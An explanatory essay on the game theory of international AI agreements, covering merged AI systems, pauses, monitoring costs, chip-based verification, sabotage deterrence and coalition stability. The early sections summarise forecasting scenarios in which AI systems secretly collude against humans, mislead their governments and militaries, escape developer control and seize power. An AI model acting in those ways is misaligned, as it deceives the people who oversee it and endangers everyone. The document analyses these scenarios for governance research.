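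This is a good argument that AI systems could eventually cooperate better than people do, but it doesn't show that they will be good at it when governments need a settlement. Until the merger is complete, the two systems also still have different goals, and they have to bargain over how much weight each system's goals get, with the same incentives to arm, threaten and bluff. After that, a merged system running in many data centres would still have to move information among them.

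### Whom would the merged system serve?

A merger combines the goals of the two systems, which may differ from the goals of the states that own them. Suppose that State A's system gives 60 percent of its weight to its government's aims and 40 percent to aims that emerged by accident in training, while State B's system gives all its weight to its government's aims. If the systems merge with equal weights, which A's diplomats could mistake for an equal deal between the governments, B's aims get 50 percent of the total weight, A's get 30 percent, and the other 20 percent goes to aims that neither government chose.

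An AI system loyal only to its own state would agree to merge if the compromise were better for that state than carrying on alone. But the merged system would belong to neither state and would sometimes decide against each of them. Under Critch's rule, it would also give less and less weight to a state whose predictions kept failing. A government that switched the system off in response would be breaking the agreement.

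AI safety researchers often want people to be able to shut down an AI system and any successor it builds. In a 2019 post, Dai argues that this may make it harder for systems under their governments' control to merge, because a rival would have little reason to hand its resources to a successor that the other state could shut down at will. These systems could then lose out to systems that escape government control. Dai concludes that any approach to safety meant to keep AI systems competitive must also preserve their ability to cooperate.

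Two states could each keep an off-switch for the merged system. Neither would depend entirely on the system behaving well, but either could threaten to shut it down whenever it wanted better terms. The theorems do not cover this case. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the parties usually continue to exist and have some control after they create a shared system, but leave that for later work.

### Two fictional mergers

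The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published two scenarios in which AI systems reach a deal of this kind. These stories reflect the group's judgement of what is plausible, so they are not evidence that such a deal will happen. They are useful mainly for thinking about what governments might fail to notice.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two endings. In the one where the AI race continues, an American system called Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart both develop goals that their makers did not intend. The systems have different goals, but in 2028 they secretly agree to support each other's interests against people. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying new weapons, and both countries arm themselves heavily.

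In 2029 the systems help to negotiate peace. They propose replacing themselves with a "consensus" successor whose goal would be to help America, China and everyone else flourish. The two systems jointly design this successor, Consensus-1, and the hardware it runs on. Under international monitoring, the United States and China each replace their old system with Consensus-1 on all of their chips.

The two AI systems do compromise, but between their own goals. Consensus-1 inherits those goals and has no rival left to restrain it. It brings great prosperity for a while, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 because people are in its way. The monitors can confirm that both countries have replaced their old systems, but they can't reliably determine the new system's goals. Agent-5 was itself built to protect the interests of an earlier system, Agent-4, so the merger preserves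 Agent-4's goals while the American government believes that the merger is preserving its own.

The second scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), involves three systems. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States, Agent-4 has escaped from its American developer, and Deep-2 secretly works against the Chinese government that relies on it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 first combine in something like a company merger, with copies of both so dependent on each other that neither can seize power alone. They gain influence over several countries' weapons but estimate that an attempt to take over the world would have only a 10 percent chance of success, so they offer Elara-3 a deal.

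Elara-3 keeps Earth, and the three AI systems divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 percent for the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but together they get three-quarters because Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. The Nash bargaining solution favours the less cautious side for similar reasons.

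In this story, Consensus-1 is a common enforcer instead of a merged system. The three systems keep their own goals, and Consensus-1 enforces the division between them, along with a public treaty on AI arms control. It needs special chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes about a year. Until then, governments have to shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power to be sure nobody is cheating.

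Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole deal, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their host governments only about the treaty. Deep-2 has the largest share, partly because the Chinese state trusts it, but that state gets nothing and later falls. What a government gains from such a deal depends on whether its system is loyal, and it may do worse with a powerful disloyal system than with a weaker loyal one.

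Daniel Kokotajlo, who also led the work on *AI 2027*, found the second scenario's sequence of events somewhat too fast and too optimistic, although he has seen similar ones in the group's simulation exercises. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. The scenario's main author borrowed Consensus-1 from the earlier story after two other endings ran into problems. He could not tell whether this reflected a real feature of the world or a lack of imagination. He thought the deal could plausibly have collapsed too, and let it hold largely because that was easier to model. The reappearance of Consensus-1 is therefore little independent evidence for the idea.

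### Would unequal systems make this deal?

In *AI 2027*, the two systems that merge differ greatly in capability. By 2028, Agent-5 far surpasses the best human experts in every field, while the Chinese system is only mildly superhuman. In a response to the scenario, the writer Gatlen argues that cooperation between the two systems is implausible.

The weaker system would struggle to tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it while they designed their successor. To make up for that risk, it might demand a share that the stronger system would not accept, much as a buyer who can't tell a good used car from a bad one won't pay a good car's price. The two would also have to extract their goals from their networks, reconcile them and put them reliably into a new system before people became suspicious or somebody built a better rival. Gatlen estimates about a 90 percent chance that accurately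 transferring Agent-5's goals would take more than a year. That estimate is intuition, and Gatlen admits to limited knowledge of verifiable contracts and of situations with several AI systems.

The verification problem is less serious when a conflict would probably destroy both systems. Gatlen imagines a fight in which Agent-5 wins 40 percent of the time, the Chinese system wins 10 percent of the time, and both are destroyed otherwise. If victory is worth 100, Agent-5 expects 40 from fighting and could offer its rival up to 60. The rival expects only 10 from fighting, so it should accept if it sees more than a one-in-six chance of getting the 60, and very weak verification could be enough. If Agent-5 instead won 85 percent of the time and its rival 10 percent, with both destroyed only 5 percent of the time, Agent-5 would offer at most 15, and the rival would have to be more than two-thirds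 sure of getting it. An unequal deal is therefore most plausible when the weaker system can still do enormous damage. Gatlen thinks the Chinese system probably could, for instance by getting China to threaten or bomb American data centres.

Gatlen suggests that the two systems might prefer to hold a lottery to decide which of them is deleted. Agent-5 would survive with probability 80 percent and its rival with probability 20 percent, which would double each system's chance of taking control compared with fighting. Nobody would have to extract or blend goals. But the loser would again have to be unable to back out, and the winner would have to be sure that no copy of the loser remained.

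## When would an agreement between two powers last?

Two states that keep their own AI systems can always go back to racing, so an agreement between them lasts only while each expects to lose by breaking it. No world court can punish a state that cheats, so the other state has to do it, and the simplest punishment is to stop cooperating too.

### The threat to race again

Suppose two states face the same choice in every period. Each gets 3 if both limit their AI programmes and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A single round of this game is a prisoner's dilemma. But because the choice repeats, each state can promise to limit its programme until it catches the other racing, and then to race forever. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that always races.

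Whether the threat works depends on how much the states value future payoffs, measured by the discount factor δ, and on how long cheating stays hidden. At δ = 0.9, a state values a payoff of 3 in the next period as much as 2.7 now. If cheating stays hidden for k periods, the cheating state gets 5 in each of them and 1 in every later period. Its average payoff per period, weighted by the discount factor, is 5 − 4δ^k, compared with 3 for honesty. A state therefore does at least as well by staying honest if δ^k is at least 0.5.

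| Discount factor | Longest detection delay at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 periods |
| 0.90 | 6 periods |
| 0.95 | 13 periods |
| 0.99 | 68 periods |

The larger the reward for cheating, the sooner a rival must be able to detect it. If the payoff from racing alone were 21 instead of 5, δ^k would have to be at least 0.9, so a state with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement only if its rival could catch it cheating within one period.

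A threat to race for ever is also harsh if inspectors make mistakes. With a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, the agreement would last 20 periods on average even if nobody cheated. The states could instead threaten to race for only a few periods before returning to the agreement, but that would deter cheating less.

This assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat after finding out. If a successful breakout instead gives the cheat permanent dominance, worth 5 in every later period, no amount of patience makes honesty, worth 3 a period, the better choice. Only the risk of discovery before the breakout succeeds can then deter the cheat. The states' patience therefore matters less than the length of the response window, the time a state has to act before a breakout becomes decisive.

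### An agreement with a clock

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long the response window would be during a pause in AI development and how it would change. A leading state and a follower six months behind it agree to stop improving their AI systems while they continue safety research. The pause lasts 36 months in the main example, and either state could secretly resume improving its systems.

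The follower can advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already worked out. Diffusion slows as the gap closes. Suppose the leader stops when the follower is 60 steps behind and advancing 10 steps a month, 2 from its own research and 8 from diffusion. Once the follower is only 30 steps behind, diffusion adds 4 steps a month, and near the end it adds almost nothing. The follower therefore needs about 12 months to catch up, compared with six if it kept its initial speed, so a leader can pause for longer than the size of its lead suggests.

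The pause stops research into more capable systems, so the leader's advantage stays the same, but both states keep building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity doubles only every year, because extra chips bring diminishing returns. A follower that breaks out after a year could then do research twice as fast as at the start. In the example, it would add 4 steps a month instead of 2 and catch up in about eight months. After two years, it would add 8 steps a month and need about five months. In the full model, catching up takes 12 months at the start, 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two, so after two years the leader has less than half the original time to react.

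This resembles the shifts in power that Powell studied, but it is harder to see because a comparison of the two states' best systems would show no change.

### What monitoring is worth paying for

A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring, and each state will pay only so much for it. In Gan's game, a state gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 1.0 from mutual racing, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 0.6 from waiting while its rival breaks out. If a state discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. A state that cheats therefore expects 3.2 − 2.2d, where d is the probability of timely discovery, so it does better by complying if d is at least 32 percent.

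If inspections uncover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, the chance of discovery within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). This reaches the required 32 percent when mw is 0.383, so halving the window doubles the monitoring the states need. Monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither state will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556 per month. The shortest window they are willing to police is therefore 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

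| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring to each state | Value of restraint after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would rather race than pay for the monitoring. The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9, after which voluntary cooperation no longer works. Changing a single assumption can move that date a long way.

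| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Both states do equal safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Equal safety research helps by making mutual restraint less dangerous, and so more valuable to both sides. By month 31.8 the game no longer applies, because so little of the 36-month pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a breakout could succeed. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that date.

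The window in this model shrinks because computing power grows, so it would stop shrinking if the states also stopped adding chips. Gan takes the growth as given, but a treaty that limited new data centres as well as research would address the cause more directly than one that paid for more and more inspectors.

### Near equals have less time

The agreement is harder to keep when the two states are more alike. A follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it from breaking the agreement would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start, and at the baseline price of monitoring, the states would not enter the agreement.

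If the two powers are also equal in capability, any secret advance immediately puts the cheating power ahead, so cooperation depends on how large a lead is decisive. Gan measures this lead in months of full-speed progress from the start of the pause. If 12 months' progress is decisive, cooperation works until month 12.4, but if six months' progress is enough, it never works.

The agreement can also end sooner if the states expect unequal shares of control. In the main example, each state expects half of the control that the winner of a race would gain, and cooperation works until month 18.9. If the leader expects 55 percent, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the date falls to month 10.8. If the follower expects 55 percent, cooperation works until month 25.7.

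### How much weight can the dates bear?

These dates come from a single-author preprint that uses illustrative parameter values. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports checking all the output.

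The finding that the window for cooperation shrinks over time is more reliable than the specific dates. In every variation that had a window at the start, it was shorter after two years. But the dates change sharply when Gan replaces the game's assumed risks with those from the underlying model of AI development. With those risks, a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, so a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race, and its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible at month 6.1. Cooperation works from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but restraint is worth so little that cooperation fails almost immediately at the baseline price of monitoring.

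Even an agreement that deters cheating may not be very safe. A 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a leader who cheated anyway, out of misjudgement or desperation, would succeed 68 percent of the time. A state that wanted protection against an irrational rival would have to pay for much more monitoring.

The game also treats being overtaken as decisive, but the underlying model alone does not support that assumption. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. The follower therefore benefits from breaking out only if it can exploit its temporary lead, for instance by disabling the leader's programme.

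### Moving no faster than safety allows

Rivals might find it easier to slow down than to stop. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two competitors that can choose any speed and change it at any time. The competitors are profit-maximising firms, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest only in a footnote that the results might apply to the United States and China.

A safety threshold rises steadily as people learn to manage more powerful systems. There is no danger while both firms' AI stays at or below the threshold. If either firm goes beyond it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits, and that risk may grow the further the firm goes. Pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises, and racing means advancing at full speed.

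Suppose the threshold rises at half of full speed. A year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 12 percent and lowers its rival's by 8 percent. Their profits grow by about 4 percent a year if both race and by about 2 percent if both pace. For simplicity, also suppose the risk of disaster is the same at any distance above the threshold.

| Yearly risk of disaster from racing | Equilibrium | Reason |
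|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Racing | Faster growth is worth more to both firms than the risk costs them |
| 2% to 6% | Racing or pacing | Both prefer pacing, but racing is the best reply to a firm that always races |
| Above 6% | Pacing | A leading firm gains by slowing down for a time even if its rival races |

In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper one is (1 − g)α, where g is how fast the threshold rises, as a fraction of full speed, α is how fast a firm's own development raises its profits, and β is how fast its rival's development lowers them. Faster safety work lowers both boundaries because a firm gives up less by pacing. If the threshold in the example rose at three-quarters of full speed, the boundaries would be 1 percent and 3 percent.

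The middle region is a trust dilemma, where the threat to race forever can keep both firms pacing. Such a threat cannot work in the lowest region, because both firms would rather race anyway. Racing there may still be terrible for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a cost of disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society.

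In one model's pacing equilibrium, a leading firm that is close enough to the threshold slows down and lets its rival catch up, and the two then advance together. A government would find this much harder to accept than a firm would, because it would have to give up its lead and trust its rival to stop when it does.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

Companies often have better models in their labs than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model so that each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time. A firm that is supposed to be pacing can then race in secret, and by the time its rival responds, its lead is too large to close.

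The length of time that progress stays hidden matters only in the middle region, where pacing survives if the delay is short enough. In the lowest region pacing already fails, and in the highest it survives any delay. Suppose the firms in the example discount future profits at 10 percent a year. If racing carries a yearly risk of 2.5 percent, they will keep pacing if progress stays hidden for no more than about 1.6 years. At a risk of 4 percent, they can tolerate a delay of almost eight years. Inspection can be slower when the technology is more dangerous, because cheating is less attractive.

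Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator based at the company. Two states could do something similar, but the model's long delays would be a poor guide for them. In the model, a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm releases it, whereas a state could use a secret system for espionage or to speed up its research. Firms in the model also cannot conquer each other, and one that falls behind keeps earning and can always retaliate. A state could not retaliate after a rival's decisive breakout.

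### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Earlier detection would help in either model, and building monitoring into the chips is one way to achieve it. *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove to outsiders how the chip had been used, or stop the chip from doing certain work.

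States could use these processors only to prove that they were keeping the agreed limits, in which case the chips could still be used to break them. Alternatively, the chips could enforce a set of rules, for example by blocking the training of a very large model that had not passed safety tests. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no government could abandon them suddenly. This comes closer to a common enforcer than an ordinary treaty does, although a state that could make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones.

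Aarne and Petrie compare the two designs with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning a race is worth W, and losing one or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability q, and otherwise the first state to cheat wins with probability f. Cheating is therefore worth W(1 − q)f on average, and a state does better by keeping the agreement as long as this is less than 1.

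| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (q) | The agreement holds if the first cheat's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

They think verification alone would probably be more stable than enforced rules, even though it leaves every state free to cheat. A state that catches its rival cheating can immediately put its own chips to work, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning near one half. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could race while its rival's chips were still locked. In Gan's terms, locked chips would lengthen the time needed to restart, and a one-month delay in restarting ends cooperation about four months sooner.

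The comparison reverses if a short breach could be decisive, because verification would give warning too late, whereas locked chips might prevent the breach. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a short breach could be decisive at present, since with almost instant monitoring a cheating state might have only hours to complete it. They also acknowledge that an agreement based on verification could collapse suddenly, because every state would hold large numbers of unrestricted chips. Their model doesn't account for a state that would rather lose and live under its rival than suffer a catastrophe. Such a state would be more tempted to race than the table implies.

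Rivals would also have to trust the hardware. A state that designed the security processor could leave itself a secret way in. One remedy is to fit two processors, one made by each side, and have the chip shut down if their results differ. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a cheat had altered a thousand devices, testing one in every thousand produced would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of finding at least one. However, a government could claim to have lost chips that it had really moved to a secret data centre, and these safeguards would not cover older chips made without the processor.

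### When inspection helps an attacker

Gan treats monitoring as an expense, but opening a secret programme to a rival is also a security risk. Coe and Vaynman (2020), whose argument Gan summarises, hold that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can also threaten a state's security. For example, data centre inspections could guide a saboteur. Sometimes any inspection thorough enough to assure the rival of compliance would reveal so much that the host would be safer without a treaty.

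Suppose we add such a loss to Gan's example, so that accepting any inspections makes each state worse off by 0.3, a fifth of its gain from cooperating. Each state will then spend at most 1.2 on monitoring instead of 1.5, and the critical window rises from 6.89 to 8.62 months. Cooperation would end at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If inspections made either state worse off by the full 1.5, there would be no agreement, however little monitoring cost.

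Agreements on AI may be especially hard to verify. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that military and civilian AI are closely integrated and often work identically. Inspectors looking for a forbidden military system would therefore have to examine a country's commercial secrets as well. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that make military systems recognisable, such as watermarks or separate hardware. This could make limits on military uses easier to check, but it would be less useful against a breakout, because a secret project to build a more capable general system need not look military.

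Monitoring built into chips might reduce how much states have to reveal to each other. In principle, it could confirm that nobody had trained a forbidden model on a chip while keeping the chip's actual use secret. Aarne and Petrie hope this would ease the conflict between transparency and security, but states would still have to account for where their chips were.

### Deterrence by sabotage

A state might deter a breakout by threatening to sabotage the project responsible, with or without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that major powers have an interest in such a standoff, which they call mutually assured AI malfunction. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes and assesses the idea. Any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, covertly if possible and by military force as a last resort.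 If every state expected this, none would try. Threatening sabotage also has an advantage over threatening to race again, because the victim would not have to catch up with the cheat.

Sabotage could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that important AI projects will probably become much better protected. If covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would depend on threatening a missile attack, and a government might attack a data centre because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a forbidden system there. Deterrence also requires each side to know what the other will not tolerate and to believe that it would respond. The standoff would not last indefinitely, because better algorithms and chips will let developers reach a given level of capability with fewer large data centres, leaving fewer obvious targets.

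Karl Mueller of RAND, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, examines the same problem from the perspective of a state that fears an attack on its AI programme. That state could protect the programme, threaten retaliation, or offer its rival something that makes attacking less attractive, such as transparency or shared technology. The threat of retaliation may not deter a small or deniable attack, because the victim may not know whom to punish and may not want to escalate. A state that is losing the race might even accept equal damage to its own AI sector in return, because it has less to lose there.

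Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe AI will do. In another chapter of the volume, Fearon argues that advanced AI is unlikely to let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. If so, a state that fell behind would still have its deterrent, and a breakout would be less decisive than assumed in this section's models. But a government that believed otherwise could still attack.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think cooperation is essential and deterrence may be worth adding. If it did not undermine cooperation, deterrence could slow development and give states time to improve safety methods and negotiate. They do not claim to know whether deterrence would make nuclear escalation more or less likely than an unrestricted race would.

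Deterrence and agreements can interfere with each other. A state that fears sabotage will want to hide its data centres and spread out its chips, which makes verification difficult. Deterrence would complement an agreement best if the states used it only against projects the agreement banned, and if inspectors could confirm compliance without learning much else. Otherwise, even a state that complied fully could be afraid to let inspectors in.

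### Where the models agree and where they differ

The models of lasting agreements share three conditions. Each state must prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing by enough to outweigh the burden of checking. Each must be able to detect cheating before the cheater gains a useful lead. The victim must also prefer responding to doing nothing, or its threat to respond won't be credible. A very dangerous technology can make quick detection less necessary, as it does for the firms in the highest region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. These conditions make an agreement possible but not certain, because two states may still race if each expects the other to.

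The models disagree about several things that matter to a negotiator.

| | Gan | Fudenberg and Koh | Aarne and Petrie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can one breakout settle the contest? | Yes | No | Yes, if the cheat wins the race that follows |
| Does more danger help cooperation? | Up to a point, then the threat to race loses credibility | Yes | Yes |
| Does cooperation become harder with time? | Yes, because computing power grows | No, because top speed stays the same and safety keeps improving | The model leaves time out |

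Models differ on whether an agreement would last over time, largely because they make different assumptions about unused capacity. In Gan's model, a state can save up computing power during a pause and use it all in a breakout, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms have the same top development speed however long they have held back. Gan's assumption is more realistic for states that keep building data centres.

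Near-equality between two powers makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to keep. Aarne and Petrie note that a state far ahead may refuse to join unless its rival offers concessions, because it already has a good chance of winning. Near equals have less reason to hold out for concessions, but in Gan's model they also have the least time to respond to a breakout. If the follower matches the leader's computing power but lags by six months, the two could not reach an agreement at the baseline price of monitoring. At half that price, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, shorter than the 4.4 months the follower would need to catch up, so an agreement could at least begin.

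## What changes when more than two states take part?

An agreement between two states fails if either would rather race. With three states, any two can also make a separate deal without the other, so the terms have to satisfy every pair as well as every state. States outside the agreement may benefit from it without sharing its burdens, or build what its members have given up.

### Divisions that no group can improve on

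A coalition game assigns each group of players a value, which is the amount its members could secure on their own. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) explains that the core of the game is the set of divisions of the total payoff that give every group at least its value, so no group can do better by leaving.

Suppose states A, B and C get nothing alone, any two of them can secure 90, and all three can secure 120. An equal split gives each state 40, so A and B could leave together and take 45 each. C would then have nothing, so it could offer B 50 and keep 40. That would leave A with nothing, and A could make C a better offer.

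No division of 120 stops this bidding. To stop it, each pair of states must receive at least 90 between them. Adding up the conditions for the three pairs counts each state's share twice, so the total must be at least half of 270, or 135. Since 120 is less than that, the core is empty. If the total were 150, an equal split would give each state 50 and each pair 100, so no state would gain by leaving. Unequal splits of 150 are also stable, provided no state takes more than 60.

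Binding promises would not remove this problem, because the states would still have to choose which promises to make while rival offers kept arriving. A large enough gain from including every state would help. The core is never empty if a newcomer always adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one. A pause on superintelligence may meet this condition, because it is worth little while any capable state continues development, so the last capable state to join adds the most. A joint project to build superintelligence may not meet it, because if two leading states can already build it, a third adds little except another claim on the benefits.

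### Why large treaties tend to ask for little

The core is based on the assumption that each group's value doesn't depend on what outsiders do. That assumption fails when outsiders share the benefits. A country that cuts its carbon emissions helps every other country, so each would like to free-ride by leaving the cuts to the others.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied treaties that no third party can enforce, so countries keep them only if it is in their interest. In both of his models, such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives a simple explanation.

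Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of emissions cut is worth 1 to every country, and a country that cuts x units bears a cost of x²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because a second would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members take one another's benefits into account, so in a treaty with m members, each cuts m units. If one leaves, each remaining member cuts one unit less.

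| Members of the treaty | Payoff to each member | Payoff to a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

With ten identical countries and no treaty, each country's payoff is 9.5. Full cooperation would raise it to 50, but any one country would do better still by leaving the others to cooperate without it. Only treaties of two or three countries are stable, and Nordhaus finds the same limit for any number of identical countries. If the world had only three countries, all of them could join, but full cooperation would raise each country's payoff only from 2.5 to 4.5. Stable coalitions therefore tend to be small when cooperation would gain the most, a pattern that *Simple dynamic climate cooperation model* traces to Barrett.

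Real treaties are larger than this. The average international environmental agreement has 25 members, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. But membership is a poor measure of success. Nordhaus reports that Barrett's later review of existing treaties found very few that made countries do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and that the successful ones penalised countries that didn't join.

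### Making outsiders pay

A penalty can change whether countries join. In the ten-country example, all ten would stay if a country that left by itself lost more than 31.5. Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He estimated what the United States would gain each year if the other rich countries had already joined and the minimum price was $25 per ton of carbon dioxide.

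| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion |
| 4 percent tariff | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion |

Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 regions. Without a tariff, none joined. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff secured all the potential gains from cooperation. At $100, even a 10 percent tariff did not persuade every region to join, because cutting emissions cost so much that most preferred to pay the penalty. The penalty is weaker still when a club has few members, because it has little trade to withhold.

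These results depend on the favourable assumptions that outsiders don't retaliate and that club members profit from the tariffs they charge. But most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them.

### Where AI differs from climate

Few countries can train the most capable AI systems, and doing so takes advanced chips from a concentrated supply chain. The technical governance team at MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that an agreement could therefore work without universal membership if its members controlled the chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such a coalition might stop an outsider from building a large data centre, whereas every country emits carbon dioxide and a climate club cannot stop non-members from burning their own coal.

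Other differences make cooperation harder on AI than on climate. A country that stays out of a climate treaty saves money and the world warms slightly more, whereas a capable state that stays out of an AI pause might gain lasting dominance or cause the disaster the pause was meant to prevent. An AI agreement can leave out most countries, but it may not survive without every country that could build the system. A penalty the size of Nordhaus's tariff would also be trivial compared with what a state could gain by staying out. Withholding chips is a much heavier penalty, but members lose sales, and a superpower can retaliate.

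The number of developers may not stay small. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that coordination will be harder if AI development spreads to more countries. It will also be harder if fewer states align with Washington or Beijing, because the two powers could no longer simply bring their allies along.

A shared danger can bring enemies together, at least for a time. MIRI's *The Coalition* cites the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, who suspended their civil war to fight Japan. They resumed it after Japan's defeat. Japan was also an outside enemy, whereas in an AI race the danger comes from the coalition members' own programmes, so each would have to give up something it hoped to use against the others.

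### Paying a laggard with knowledge

Rewards, like penalties, can keep a state out of a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a leader that shares discoveries with a laggard if the laggard stays out. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

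In the model, two states can pay for research in each period. Research sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. Any discovery might create transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting benefit. Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both go back to the equilibrium without sharing, which is usually a race.

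Under the deal, the laggard gets useful technology without paying for research or repeating the leader's mistakes. The leader faces fewer accidents and is certain to reach transformative AI first. The deal avoids a race because the laggard gives up on getting there first, but the leader does not share control of the AI it builds.

Money may not achieve the same result as sharing knowledge. If the leader makes a single payment, the laggard can take it and still race. If the leader pays in instalments, its lead keeps growing, and it may eventually have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this and may race before it falls too far behind. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again.

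The size of the gap between the leader and the laggard can decide whether a deal is possible. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states cooperate when the laggard is two discoveries behind. The laggard would rather try to overtake if it is only one behind, and the leader feels safe enough to stop sharing if the gap is three or more. When Stafford and Trager made losing the race a quarter as bad for both states, the leader refused to share at any gap because it had less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make this kind of deal easier, contrary to what most race models suggest.

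Some of these deals can survive without verification. In one version of the model, the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is a long way off or accidents are very harmful, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but the deal may collapse if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share. In each version, only one side can hide what it is doing, so neither shows that a deal would hold if both could cheat unseen.

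The model also has only two players. Extending its logic to several laggards suggests that a leader would make its best offers to the states close behind it. A state with no chance of catching up might get nothing, unless accidents in its own programme could hurt the leader.

### What can smaller states do?

States that cannot win the AI race still have choices, the simplest of which is to join a leader. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, an American data centre programme, and according to Chatham House, it used its capital and energy to obtain access to advanced models. Forethought, a research group, advises middle powers (states with real economic or military weight that are not superpowers) to bargain while the United States still needs their help against China.

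*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls allying with the leader in an AI race the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the leader wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a ruinous war, and respects its ally's sovereignty once it no longer needs the ally. If each of these four conditions had an independent 70 percent chance of being met, the wager would succeed 24 percent of the time.

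States that depend on another country's AI risk losing access to it even before anyone wins the AI race. In June 2026, a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

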